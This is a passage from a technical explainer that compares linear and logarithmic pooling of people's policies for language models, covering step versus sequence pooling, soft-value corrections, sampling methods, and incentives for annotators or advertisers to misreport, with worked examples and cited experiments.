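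$$\frac{P(\text{all choose }y)}{P(\text{all choose }y')}=\prod_i\frac{\sigma(\Delta_i)}{\sigma(-\Delta_i)}=e^{\sum_i\Delta_i}.$$

The unanimous labels follow the product of people's choice models, so dividing the fitted log-odds by $n$ gives the logarithmic pool. Our two writers both choose the blunt critique over the gentle one with probability 2/27, and both choose the gentle one with probability 8/27. The ratio of 4 gives log-odds of $\ln 4$ in favor of the gentle critique, and half of that, about 0.69, is the log-odds under the logarithmic pool.

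But the developer then discards the other 17/27 of the labels, and more types would usually make unanimity rarer. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods like DPO can't avoid this waste when there are more than three types. Any loss function that trains the policy directly and reaches the right answer then has to ignore every disagreement.

They tested the unanimous-label method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on labels from three simulated types of people, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. The reward model agreed with the average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, up from 89.6% with the ordinary method, and DPO agreed on 71.7%, up from 67.4%. But they built the training set by redrawing the three labels for each pair until all three matched, so these gains came with many more labels than the ordinary method used.

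The alternative is to fit a separate reward model for each type and average the results, which is logarithmic pooling carried out explicitly. This uses all the labels, but each fit needs enough data. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that if each annotator compares a pair a fixed number of times, the averaged fits favour the wrong reply in some populations, and recruiting more annotators doesn't help. With a single comparison per annotator, a fit restricted to a bounded range can only take one of two values, so averaging the fits gives no information beyond the pooled win probability. Detecting an average gap of $\varepsilon$ requires the number of comparisons per annotator to grow at least in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$. If annotators could report accurate probabilities instead of single choices, the developer could average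 their log-odds directly.

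## Does pooling each step give the same policy as pooling whole sequences?

Pooling each step usually gives a different policy from pooling whole sequences, under both linear and logarithmic pooling. A language model writes a reply one token at a time, and a robot carries out a plan one movement at a time, so a system can pool people's policies in two ways. Step pooling combines people's probabilities for the next token or movement, draws one, and repeats. Sequence pooling combines their probabilities for complete replies or plans. Chan, Liu and colleagues note in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) that most systems that combine language models while they write use step pooling, because sequence pooling is generally intractable.

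### When the linear pool mixes up replies

Suppose every reply has two tokens. Person 1 always writes "aa" and person 2 always writes "bb", and each would write their own letter second even if the other letter came first. With equal weights, the linear pool gives:

| | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence pooling | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Step pooling, fixed weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

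Step pooling draws a new person for each token, so half of the replies are "ab" or "ba", which neither person would write. Advertisements for a "Gamma Resort" can arise in the same way.

To find the repair, let $h$ be the steps so far and $\pi_i(h)$ the probability that person $i$'s policy gives to them. Under sequence pooling, the probability that $a$ comes next is the pooled probability of $h$ followed by $a$, divided by the pooled probability of $h$:

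$$\pi_{\text{lin}}(a\mid h)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(h)\,\pi_i(a\mid h)}{\sum_j w_j\,\pi_j(h)}=\sum_i w_i(h)\,\pi_i(a\mid h),\qquad w_i(h)=\frac{w_i\,\pi_i(h)}{\sum_j w_j\,\pi_j(h)}.$$

The system can still pool one step at a time if it weights each person by how well their policy predicted the steps so far. After "a", person 2's weight is zero and the reply has to be "aa". In the hotel example, suppose the Beta Resort's model gives "Gamma" a probability of 0.01 and the other hotel's model gives it 0.99. Once the advertisement contains "Gamma", the weights change from 0.5 each to 0.01 and 0.99, and the Beta Resort's model has almost no effect on the next word.

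The repair needs only a running product of each model's probabilities, not information about later steps. Randomly choosing one person's model at the start and using it to write the whole reply gives the same distribution and runs only one model.

A mixed sequence can be acceptable. If "a" and "b" are jazz and folk songs on a shared playlist, "ab" gives each person one song they like, while sequence pooling gives one of them no songs they like. Fixed weights are reasonable when each step matters on its own, but they suit sentences less well because the words have to make sense together.

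### Disagreement that comes later

Under the logarithmic pool, step pooling gives the wrong policy because it doesn't account for disagreement about later steps. Suppose the writing assistant first chooses whether to discuss a draft's plot or its prose. Both people assign probability 0.6 to the plot and 0.4 to the prose. If the assistant discusses the plot, person 1 assigns probability 0.9 to praise and 0.1 to criticism, and person 2 assigns the reverse. They agree completely on what to say about the prose.

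| | Plot, praise | Plot, criticism | Plot in total | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Person 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Step pooling | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Sequence pooling | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Step pooling keeps the plot's probability at 0.6, since both people chose that number. Sequence pooling gives each of the two replies about the plot the geometric mean of 0.54 and 0.06, which is 0.18. These add up to 0.36, compared with 0.40 for the prose, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.47 for the plot and 0.53 for the prose.

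This is the effect of grouping again, with replies grouped by their next token. If $Z(h)$ is the overlap of people's distributions over everything that could follow $h$, then

$$\pi_{\log}(a\mid h)=\frac{Z(ha)}{Z(h)}\prod_i\pi_i(a\mid h)^{w_i},\qquad Z(h)=\sum_a Z(ha)\prod_i\pi_i(a\mid h)^{w_i},$$

where $ha$ means $h$ followed by $a$, and $Z$ is one for a finished reply. Step pooling leaves out $Z(ha)$, which is 0.6 after the plot and 1 after the prose.

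The two rules therefore fail for different reasons. To pool a step, we rule out every sequence that doesn't begin with $h$, which is a shared update, and group the remaining sequences by their next step. Grouping doesn't cause the linear pool's failure, because that pool has the marginalization property, but the update changes its weights. The logarithmic pool has external Bayesianity, so it can handle the update, but grouping discards the overlap within each group. A rule with both properties would avoid the problem, but only dictatorships have both.

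As with the two wordings of the gentle critique, lowering the plot's probability makes sense if each person would dislike what the other wants to say, but not if they just phrase the same points differently. Step pooling does not penalise differences in phrasing, at least if the first token determines the kind of reply.

But step pooling has its own bias, towards generic openings that are likely under every policy. Chan and colleagues illustrate this by multiplying the probabilities that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, gives after "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They generated 200 completions, scored each one by both methods, and compared the scores with the probabilities GPT-2 gives after "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for the sequence scores and 0.090 for the step scores. Step pooling gave too much probability to "a great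 guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. This is one pair of prompts on an old model, but it shows how large the difference can be.

### Averaging soft action values

Sequence pooling treats a whole reply as one decision, so multiplying policies still gives the best policy for the averaged reward. Logarithmic step pooling instead averages people's soft action values. Person $i$'s soft action value $Q_i(s,a)$ is the reward they expect if the system takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and their own best policy makes every later choice, including that policy's bonus for randomness. The pooling averages these values because, with temperature $\beta$, each person's best policy is $\pi_i(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q_i(s,a)/\beta}$.

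That average is too optimistic, because person 1 values a discussion of the plot on the assumption that praise will probably follow, and person 2 on the assumption that criticism will. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) proves that the average of two soft action values is never below the optimal value for the averaged reward. It also bounds the excess by the Rényi divergence of order 1/2 between the two policies, added up along the path of an imagined opponent who steers towards situations where the policies differ most. That divergence is $-2$ times the log of the equal-weight overlap. In the plot example with $\beta=1$, the bound is 1.02 and the true excess is 0.51.

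A further bound limits the value lost by acting on the average. It is the sum of the bounds on the excess for the situations the combined policy would visit. Haarnoja and colleagues call it "likely quite loose". It also becomes infinite for deterministic policies that differ, so it is useful only when people's policies are fairly random.

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, replaced the bound with an exact correction. The optimal soft action value for the averaged reward is

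$$Q^*(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,a)-C(s,a),$$

$$C(s,a)=-\beta\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\log\sum_{a'}e^{-C(s',a')/\beta}\prod_i\pi_i(a'\mid s')^{w_i}\right],$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count less.

The proof uses the standard equations for an optimal policy. If $\bar r$ is the averaged reward,

$$Q^*(s,a)=\bar r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^*(s')],\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

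Each person has a $V_i$ defined in the same way, and $Q_i=V_i+\beta\log\pi_i$. Substituting this and the claimed form of $Q^*$ into $V^*$ gives

$$V^*(s')=\sum_i w_iV_i(s')+\beta\log\sum_{a'}e^{-C(s',a')/\beta}\prod_i\pi_i(a'\mid s')^{w_i}.$$

The averaged reward and the discounted $V_i$ terms add up to $\sum_i w_iQ_i(s,a)$, and what remains is exactly $-C(s,a)$.

The correction measures how much people's policies will disagree after an action. In the plot example, with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both 1, it is $-\ln 0.6$, or about 0.51, for the plot and zero for the prose. Subtracting it reduces the plot's relative weight from 0.6 to 0.36, the same as in sequence pooling. For text without discounting, $e^{-C/\beta}$ always equals the overlap $Z(ha)$.

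The correction and sequence pooling give different results when chance affects what happens next. Pooling people's distributions over whole histories would raise the probability of lucky events after which everyone agrees, but no policy can bring those events about. Hunt and colleagues' formula instead averages the log over the possible events, so it changes only the system's own choices.

For a small problem, we can compute the correction by starting with $C=0$ everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly. The first round measures disagreement at the next step only, and each later round adds one more step. The calculation requires people's policies and a record of what actions lead to, but not people's rewards. For robots, Hunt and colleagues trained a neural network to satisfy the equation on recorded experience, using sampled actions to estimate the sum. They wanted one network to cover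 every possible weighting, and they warn that this becomes much harder with more than two policies. A group with fixed weights would need only one correction.

### When does the correction matter?

Simple averaging works well when the choices that matter for one policy's task matter little for the other's. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a simulated arm to push a cylinder to a given horizontal position, and separately to a given vertical one. For three combined targets, averaging the soft action values left the cylinder 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15 from its goal on average, compared with 0.11, 0.12 and 0.18 for policies trained directly on the combined goals. They also combined a real robot's policy for stacking Lego blocks with one for avoiding an obstacle. The combined policy succeeded in all ten trials, while the stacking policy succeeded in three and the avoidance policy in none.

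People who share an assistant may disagree much more than that, and Hunt and colleagues designed a task for such cases. On an 8-by-8 grid, two policies each earn a reward of 1 in the bottom-left corner, but on different squares. Both earn 0.75 in the top-right corner, which makes it the better compromise, since the bottom-left squares average only 0.5 with equal weights. Both policies head for the bottom left, so simple averaging does too, while the corrected policy goes to the top right.

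They then built versions of this task for four simulated bodies: a point mass, a jointed arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged "ant". They did three training runs for the ball and five for the point mass and the ant. Simple averaging did poorly on all four bodies. Scoring each action by the highest combined reward expected from any existing policy worked for the ball and the ant, but mostly missed the shared target with the point mass and the arm. The corrected policy found the shared target in every version. When two goals for the ant had no compromise between them, simple averaging left it stuck between the two, while the corrected policy took it to one of them.

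To get these results for the arm and the ball, Hunt and colleagues had to add experience from a policy trained to reach the shared target, because the original policies rarely reached it. A developer whose data contain few compromises would face the same problem. The results also depended on the temperature. If it was too low, each policy often found only one way to earn its reward, and all the methods behaved similarly.

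### What token-by-token training justifies

Dütting and colleagues argue for pooling advertisers' models one token at a time by citing their results on the two ways of training one model for everyone. Each model's weight is its advertiser's share of the total bids.

Training on everyone's combined data gives the linear pool (Proposition 4.1), and training from a shared reference policy on the averaged reward gives the logarithmic pool (Proposition 4.3). In both results, the model learns to choose a single next token after a given text, so the pools are of next-token distributions.

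Both results are correct for a single token, but their assumptions remove the difference between steps and sequences. Proposition 4.1 requires every dataset to contain the same preceding texts in the same proportions. Complete replies from people who write differently would violate this. In the first example, person 2's data contain no reply that begins with "a", so every continuation of "a" in the combined data comes from person 1. A model trained on the merged replies would learn the repaired weights and never write "ab".

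In Proposition 4.3, the preceding texts come from a fixed dataset, so choosing one token doesn't affect which choices come later. If the reward depends on the complete reply, the best next token depends on what will follow it, and pooling the next-token distributions leaves out the correction for this.

Training on complete replies makes a language model's next-token probabilities reflect the value of what usually follows. Each person's policy therefore reflects how the rest of the reply is likely to go if that same policy writes it. Dütting and colleagues argue that language models don't plan ahead and represent preferences only over the next token, which describes how a model generates text but leaves out this effect of training.

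### Sampling whole replies from the logarithmic pool

Pooling whole sequences exactly during generation requires the overlap $Z(ha)$ for every possible next token, and each overlap is a sum over every possible continuation. Scoring a finished reply is much easier because it takes only one pass through each model. *Diffusion Language Model Parallel Decoding via Product-of-Experts Bridge* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to sample from an easier distribution and then correct for the difference.

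Rejection sampling can draw exactly from the logarithmic pool of whole replies. The system draws a reply from the linear pool and accepts it with probability equal to the geometric mean of people's probabilities divided by their arithmetic mean. That ratio never exceeds one, and the expected share of replies accepted equals the overlap. In the original writing-assistant example, the system would accept 64% of draws. But if every reply involved 200 choices of phrasing on which people differed 60 to 40, it would accept fewer than 2%, and would have to generate about 59 complete replies, on average, to get one it accepted.

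Importance sampling avoids rejection. It draws a batch of replies from the easier distribution, weights each by how much that distribution underrepresents it, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. The method is exact only as the batch size approaches infinity. Chan and colleagues cite a result that the batch size needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the target from the easier distribution.

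They use sequential Monte Carlo, which corrects the replies while it writes them. For the logarithmic pool, it works as follows:

1. Start several partial replies, called particles, with equal weights.
2. Extend each particle by a token drawn from the step pool.
3. Multiply the particle's weight by the overlap of people's next-token distributions at that step.
4. If the weights become too uneven, redraw the particles in proportion to their weights, so that promising ones multiply and others disappear.
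5. When all the replies are finished, pick one in proportion to its weight.

In the plot example, the next step multiplies the weight of a particle that chose the plot by 0.6 and leaves the weight of one that chose the prose unchanged. With many particles, the plot's share falls from 0.6 to 0.47, as it should. With one particle, the method is the same as step pooling.

The extra computing time is moderate if the models divide text into the same tokens. On a task of writing structured data, a single 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 0.33 seconds per answer. Step pooling of two prompts took 1.93 seconds, and sequential Monte Carlo took 4.62 seconds with 10 particles and 19.54 with 75. If the models use different tokens, Chan and colleagues pool them byte by byte, which took 76 to 155 seconds with 10 particles.

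An earlier study, *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025), found that uncorrected step pooling approximated the sequence-level product significantly worse in every domain it tested. Better approximation can also improve answers. Chan and colleagues gave the Phi-4 model two prompts for a word-sorting task. The better prompt alone and step-by-step logarithmic pooling of both prompts each scored 26.2%. Using 10 particles raised the pooled score to 28.5%, although the 95% confidence intervals for the two pooled scores overlap slightly. In similar tests of a pool that takes the minimum probability instead of the geometric mean, skipping the redrawing in step 4 made almost no difference, so most of the improvement seems to come from the weights. These tasks have correct answers, so the scores don't measure whether people with different wishes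 would prefer the sequence-pooled replies.

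## Who has more influence under each rule, and can a person gain by misreporting?

A person's influence can't exceed their weight under the linear pool, but under the logarithmic pool it also depends on how decisive their policy is and has no upper limit. A person can gain by exaggerating under either rule, though exaggeration usually achieves far more under the logarithmic one.

### Inverse temperature as a hidden weight

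The logarithmic pool of Boltzmann policies adds up $w_i\lambda_i r_i$, so a person's rewards count in proportion to their weight times their inverse temperature. Let $\Lambda=\sum_j w_j\lambda_j$ be the average inverse temperature. Then

$$\pi_{\log}(a)\propto\exp\left(\Lambda\sum_i\frac{w_i\lambda_i}{\Lambda}\,r_i(a)\right),$$

and person $i$'s effective weight is $w_i\lambda_i/\Lambda$.

Doubling person 1's inverse temperature in the writing-assistant example changes their policy to about (0.80, 0.003, 0.20). The assigned weights stay equal, but the effective weights become 2/3 and 1/3. The last two columns give expected rewards on the original scale.

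| | A (blunt) | B (praise) | C (gentle) | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, before | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.320 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Linear pool, after | 0.419 | 0.322 | 0.260 | 2.45 | 2.07 |
| Logarithmic pool, before | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Logarithmic pool, after | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.531 | 3.09 | 1.97 |

Person 2 used to do better under the logarithmic pool than under the linear one, but now does worse. On the scale where the gentle critique has zero reward, person 2 now gets −0.715 from the logarithmic pool and −0.648 from the linear one. If person 1's policy became sharper still, until that person always chose the blunt critique, the linear pool would approach (0.52, 0.32, 0.16). The logarithmic pool would approach always giving the blunt critique, even though person 2 still has half the assigned weight.

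Whether person 1 should gain this much depends on why their policy became sharper. If they now care twice as much about the tone of a critique, a rule that adds up welfare should give their preferences twice the weight. If they care as much as before but choose more consistently, the rule gives them more weight for their consistency, which has little to do with how much is at stake for them.

A policy's sharpness may not come from the person it models. A developer who trains one person's model with half the usual temperature $\beta$ doubles that person's effective weight relative to everyone else's. Someone who rated few replies may also end up with a flat policy and little influence, because a model trained on little data often stays close to its starting point. A developer could give all the policies the same entropy by raising each to a suitable power, but that would also erase real differences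 in how much people care.

### Ranking policies instead of adding rewards

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, object to adding rewards because doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest total, although it doesn't change how that person ranks the policies. They use only the rankings. There are infinitely many policies, so they define a policy's rank for a person as the fraction of all policies that the person likes no better than that policy. With one decision and three actions, the policies form a triangle whose corners are the policies that always take the same action, and the rank is a share of the triangle's area. For decisions made in sequence, they describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, and the rank is a share of a volume.

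In the writing-assistant example, both people give the policy of always offering the gentle critique a rank of 75%, compared with 52% for the original logarithmic pool and 45% for the original linear pool. Every other policy is ranked below 75% by at least one person, so a rule that maximises the lowest rank always gives the gentle critique. Doubling person 1's inverse temperature doesn't affect this rule.

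Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always has a rank of at least $1/e$, or about 37%, for everyone, regardless of how many people there are or how much they disagree. The centre of mass of the space of policies is one such policy, because any flat cut through it leaves at least that share of the volume on each side. For a single decision, the centre of mass is the uniform policy, so the guarantee alone is modest. Their algorithm is more useful, as it searches for the policy with the highest guaranteed rank.

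One experiment tested several rules on a simulated inspector who can check one of five warehouses at a time. Each simulated person penalised incidents at certain warehouses, and the sizes of their penalties differed widely. With five people who each cared about a different warehouse, the Gini index of their normalised rewards (zero means perfect equality) was 0.44 when the inspector maximised total reward and 0.02 when it maximised the lowest rank. However, the total was computed on the raw scales, and rescaling each person's rewards to run from 0 to 1 before adding them would have given a stronger baseline.

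The rankings cover random policies as well as single actions, so they contain more information than the word "ordinal" might suggest. Person 1's ranking shows that the gentle critique is three-quarters of the way from their worst action to their best. A Boltzmann policy shows this too, so a developer could use the method without knowing anyone's inverse temperature. The method discards the overall strength of each person's preferences, so someone who barely cares about the outcome counts as much as someone who cares intensely. Only people who are completely indifferent are left out. Alamdari and colleagues say that their algorithms need further advances to handle more than thousands of people, situations and actions, and a language model has far more possible replies than that.

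### How far can one report move the pool?

The total variation distance between two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. If person $i$ replaces the report $\pi_i$ with $\pi_i'$, the linear pool changes by $w_i(\pi_i'-\pi_i)$, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{\text{lin}}',\pi_{\text{lin}})=w_i\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi_i',\pi_i)\le w_i.$$

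Someone with a tenth of the weight can therefore change an action's probability by at most 0.1, whatever the others report.

The logarithmic pool has no such bound. Suppose everyone else's reports are positive everywhere, and person $i$ knows them and wants the pool to equal some positive policy $q$. Person $i$ can report

$$\pi_i'(a)\propto\left(\frac{q(a)}{\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(a)^{w_j}}\right)^{1/w_i}.$$

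Raising this to the power $w_i$ and multiplying by the other people's terms gives exactly $q$. So anyone with positive weight who reports last can dictate the pool, although someone with a small weight has to make an extreme report to do it.

Limiting how extreme reports can be restores a bound on one person's influence over the logarithmic pool, but the bound is looser than the linear pool's. Suppose ten people have equal weights, there are two actions, and the developer mixes 1% of the uniform distribution into every policy, so all probabilities lie between 0.005 and 0.995. One person can then move the linear pool by at most 0.099 and the logarithmic pool by up to 0.26. The logarithmic figure applies when the rest of the group is evenly split, and one person has less effect if the others strongly agree.

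### Does more weight always help?

In Dütting and colleagues' token auction, advertisers buy their weights with bids, so a higher bid ought to get them a better result. Dütting and colleagues assume little about what an advertiser wants. One distribution is better than another only if it brings every token's probability at least as close to the advertiser's desired value, without crossing to the other side of that value. For an advertiser who wants (0.6, 0.4), the distribution (0.7, 0.3) is better than (0.8, 0.2), but (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2) are not comparable.

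By this standard, more weight always helps an advertiser under the linear pool. The gap between the pool and advertiser $i$'s desired distribution is $1-w_i$ times the gap between the other advertisers' average and that distribution. Raising $w_i$ shrinks every token's gap by the same factor and never reverses its sign.

For the logarithmic pool, Dütting and colleagues give a counterexample in which increasing an advertiser's weight moves a token's probability away from what that advertiser wants. Two advertisers want the distributions (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) over three tokens. If one advertiser has zero weight, the pool is the other's distribution, so the first token has probability 0.5, as both want. If that advertiser's weight rises to a half, the pool becomes (5/9, 2/9, 2/9), and the first token's probability is 5/9.

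This failure is less serious than it sounds, because the KL divergence of the pool from the first advertiser's distribution still falls from 0.42 when that advertiser has no weight to 0.11 when it has half the weight and zero when it has all of it. Giving an advertiser more weight never increases this divergence, because the logarithmic pool minimises the weighted sum of its divergences from the advertisers' distributions.

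Both results assume that people want the pool to match their own distribution. Suppose instead that someone wants the first action every time, and their policy is (0.6, 0.4) only because they choose imprecisely. If the other person's policy is (0.9, 0.1), giving the imprecise chooser more weight makes the first action less likely under either rule.

The auction's payments, which resemble those of a second-price auction, depend on this kind of monotonicity. For a fixed random draw, raising an advertiser's bid from zero changes the selected token at most once, to a token that the advertiser wants chosen more often than the other advertisers' pool would choose it. The advertiser pays the bid at which the change happens, or nothing if there is no change. If two advertisers each bid 1 and always want different tokens, each pays about 0.19 per token on average.

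Dütting and colleagues assume that the auctioneer knows every advertiser's model, so advertisers can be strategic only about their bids. They consider it implausible that anyone could gain by misreporting token probabilities. But in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) consider the auction easy to manipulate if advertisers can misreport their models. They also point out that an airline could pay for the words of a sentence about cheap flights to Hawaii and then lose the bidding for the word that names the airline.

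### The gains from exaggeration

Suppose one person wants the policy (0.6, 0.4) and has equal weight with another who reports (0.2, 0.8). If the first person reports honestly, the first action gets a probability of 0.40 under the linear pool and 0.38 under the logarithmic pool. To get 0.6 under the linear pool, they need a report $x$ with $(x+0.2)/2=0.6$, so they report (1, 0). Under the logarithmic pool, the pooled odds must be 1.5. The other person's odds are 0.25, and $\sqrt{9\times0.25}=1.5$, so the first person reports odds of 9, which is (0.9, 0.1). Park and colleagues use the same two people to show that a person can also gain by exaggerating under the rule that takes the minimum of people's probabilities.

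In larger groups, a person can gain more by misreporting under the logarithmic pool than under the linear pool, even though the logarithmic pool required a milder lie in the example above. If nine people report (0.2, 0.8), the tenth can raise the linear pool's probability for the first action from 0.24 to at most 0.28. Under the logarithmic pool, the tenth person can still get exactly 0.6 by reporting odds of about 15 million to one.

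Both people may exaggerate. In the two-person case, reports under the linear pool settle at (1, 0) and (0, 1), giving a pooled probability of 0.5, but reports under the logarithmic pool never settle. If the first person reports (0.9, 0.1), the second does best by giving the first action a probability of about 0.007. The first person then does best by raising their own report for that action to about 0.997, and each further round requires more extreme numbers. A floor on the reported probabilities would stop the escalation with the two people at opposite limits, and the pooled probability would again be 0.5.

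*Settling the Score* (Elkind, Greger and colleagues, 2023) studies the same problem for groups that divide a budget or a conference's time. Each person proposes a division and wants the result to be as close to it as possible in total variation. Under both the average and the rescaled geometric mean, a person can sometimes gain by misreporting, but an honest person never does worse by taking part than by abstaining.

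Under some rules, no one can gain by misreporting, even without payments. With two options and an odd number of people, the group can use the median proposal. Someone who wants more than the median can change it only by reporting less than the median, which lowers it. With more options, the rules that prevent gains from misreporting have other drawbacks. One picks the division with the smallest total distance from people's proposals, so if 60% of people want everything spent on roads and 40% want everything spent on parks, roads get the whole budget. Another, called independent markets, would split that budget 60 to 40. But if two people propose (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), it returns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), although both wanted 0.8 for the first option. The average gives that option 0.8, and the logarithmic pool gives it everything. Elkind and colleagues cite a proof by Brandt and colleagues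 that no rule can be immune to misreporting, proportional in cases like the roads and parks, and efficient.

People who want a particular distribution can overshoot it, so they need some idea of what others will report. This isn't a concern for those who only want high expected reward. In the original writing-assistant example, if person 1 claims to want only blunt critiques, their expected reward rises from 2.32 to 2.56 under the linear pool and from 2.50 to 4.00 under the logarithmic pool.

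Putting everyone's rewards on a common scale doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyse training on summed rewards with a penalty for departing from the starting model. They require each group's reported rewards to be nonnegative and to have either a fixed sum or a fixed maximum. If a group values replies unequally but gives even its least favourite a positive reward, it can gain by understating that reward, whatever the others report. When the lowest reward is already zero, honesty is still suboptimal under a condition that Sun and colleagues consider very likely to hold.

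The ranking method has a similar weakness. Person 1 can't gain by multiplying all their rewards, but they can gain by understating how much they like the compromise. If they claim a reward of 2 for the gentle critique instead of 3, the policy with the highest guaranteed rank includes blunt critiques 11% of the time, and person 1's true expected reward rises from 3 to 3.11. Alamdari and colleagues expect that no reasonable rule of this kind is fully immune to manipulation. They argue that manipulation would be difficult if the system infers rewards from behaviour, since people would have to act in ways that produce a useful false reward. That is plausible when the false reward has to be precise, but an annotator who wants to look more decisive only has to pick their favourite every time, and the resulting policy would look the same as that of a decisive person.

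### Charging people for their influence

Park and colleagues propose making people pay for the effect they have on others. Let $P_j$ be person $j$'s report, and let $d(P_j,q)$ measure how far the pool $q$ is from it. The rule chooses the $q$ with the smallest total distance and charges person $i$

$$c_i=\sum_{j\neq i}d(P_j,q)-\min_{q'}\sum_{j\neq i}d(P_j,q').$$

This charge is the extra distance that the others bear because person $i$ took part. Suppose person $i$ wants to minimise the distance from their true policy $p_i$ plus the charge. They can't affect the second term of the charge, so they want $q$ to minimise $d(p_i,q)+\sum_{j\neq i}d(P_j,q)$. The rule picks such a $q$ if they report $p_i$, so honesty is their best choice whatever the others report. Economists call this a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment.

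With equal weights, the rule gives the linear pool if $d$ is KL(person, pool) and the logarithmic pool if $d$ is KL(pool, person). For the person who wants (0.6, 0.4) and faces (0.2, 0.8), the costs are:

| | Distance from own policy | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, honest report | 0.081 | 0.092 | 0.173 |
| Linear pool, reporting (1, 0) | 0 | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| Logarithmic pool, honest report | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.184 |
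| Logarithmic pool, reporting (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.382 | 0.382 |

Exaggeration still gets this person the policy they want, but the charge makes it a bad deal.

The scheme assumes that people want the pool to be close to their own policy, and that they measure closeness with the same divergence that the rule minimises. A developer who switches from linear to logarithmic pooling therefore has to assume that people's goals are different too. If the person in the table cares only about expected reward, in the units that their Boltzmann policy implies, their best report under the logarithmic pool is (0.36, 0.64), which falsely claims a preference for the action they like less. The charge is designed for someone who also values randomness, so a person who doesn't would rather have less influence and pay less.

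Sun and colleagues design similar payments for people who do want expected reward. Their payments, like Park and colleagues', require the system to find the best policy exactly. Soumalias and colleagues note that lying can become profitable again if the system finds only an approximate optimum. Their own auction, MOSAIC, generates a limited number of candidate replies and selects one at random, with probabilities that depend on the reference policy and the sum of the advertisers' rewards. This approximates the plain product with the extra copies of the reference divided out. MOSAIC's payments make honesty the best choice for whatever candidates the system generates, even if there are only a few.

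Charging advertisers is natural, but charging members of the public is much less so, as is charging annotators, whom developers normally pay. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as taxes, or that companies could build them into annotators' pay. Either way, the scheme treats a unit of money as worth the same to everyone. A charge that would make a poor person give up some of their influence may be trivial to a rich person, so willingness to pay measures how much someone cares no better than a sharp policy does.

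## What have experiments comparing the two rules found?

In most experiments that compare them, the logarithmic pool or a close variant has scored higher than the linear pool. But nearly all of these experiments combine several attempts at the same task, so they measure how well each rule handles errors, not how well it serves people who want different things.

### Five learners in a maze

The oldest comparison comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn reward. Wiering and van Hasselt (2008), in *Ensemble Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning*, combined five learning algorithms in one agent that navigated mazes. Each algorithm had its own Boltzmann policy. To choose a move, the agent combined the five probabilities for each action, for example by adding or multiplying them, and rescaled the results. Adding gives the equal-weight linear pool, and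 multiplying gives the equal-weight logarithmic pool if the agent also takes the fifth root of each product before rescaling.

Multiplying the algorithms' policies and majority voting both did significantly better than the single algorithms. This shows that combining the algorithms helps, but not how much better multiplying is than adding. Wiering and van Hasselt warn that, under multiplication, one algorithm can veto an action by giving it zero probability, though Boltzmann policies always give every action some probability.

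If the logarithmic pool does better than the linear pool, part of the reason may be that its probabilities are sharper. Suppose four algorithms give the better of two moves a probability of 0.95, and a fifth, still untrained, gives it 0.5. The linear pool picks the better move 86% of the time and the logarithmic pool 91%. Raising the linear pool's probabilities to the power 1.3 and rescaling them would also give 91%. So the logarithmic pool can earn more reward just by making fewer random moves, and giving the algorithms equal weights doesn't correct for this.

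The success of majority voting supports the same conclusion, because a vote uses only each policy's most probable action. Counting votes amounts to averaging policies that each put all their probability on one action. Averaging can therefore work well here if the policies concentrate enough of their probability on one action.

Duell and Udluft (2013), in *Ensembles for Continuous Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, extended this work to continuous actions, such as the force on a swinging pole or the settings of a gas turbine. They combined 25 separately trained policies by taking the mean of the proposed actions, by finding the densest cluster, and in several other ways, and all the methods gave comparable results. The first method corresponds to the equal-weight logarithmic pool and the second to the linear pool, although Duell and Udluft didn't set out to compare the pools. If each proposal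 is the center of a narrow normal distribution of the same width, the logarithmic pool peaks at the mean of the proposals and the linear pool peaks where they are most crowded.

The mean and the densest cluster would differ much more if the policies had different goals. For example, if half steer left around a tree and half steer right, the mean action leads into the tree.

All the policies in these two studies were trained to earn the same reward, so when one of the five maze algorithms differed from the others, it was probably wrong, and reducing its influence was likely to help. A person who disagrees with four others about how an assistant should write isn't wrong in that sense.

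### Combining motor skills

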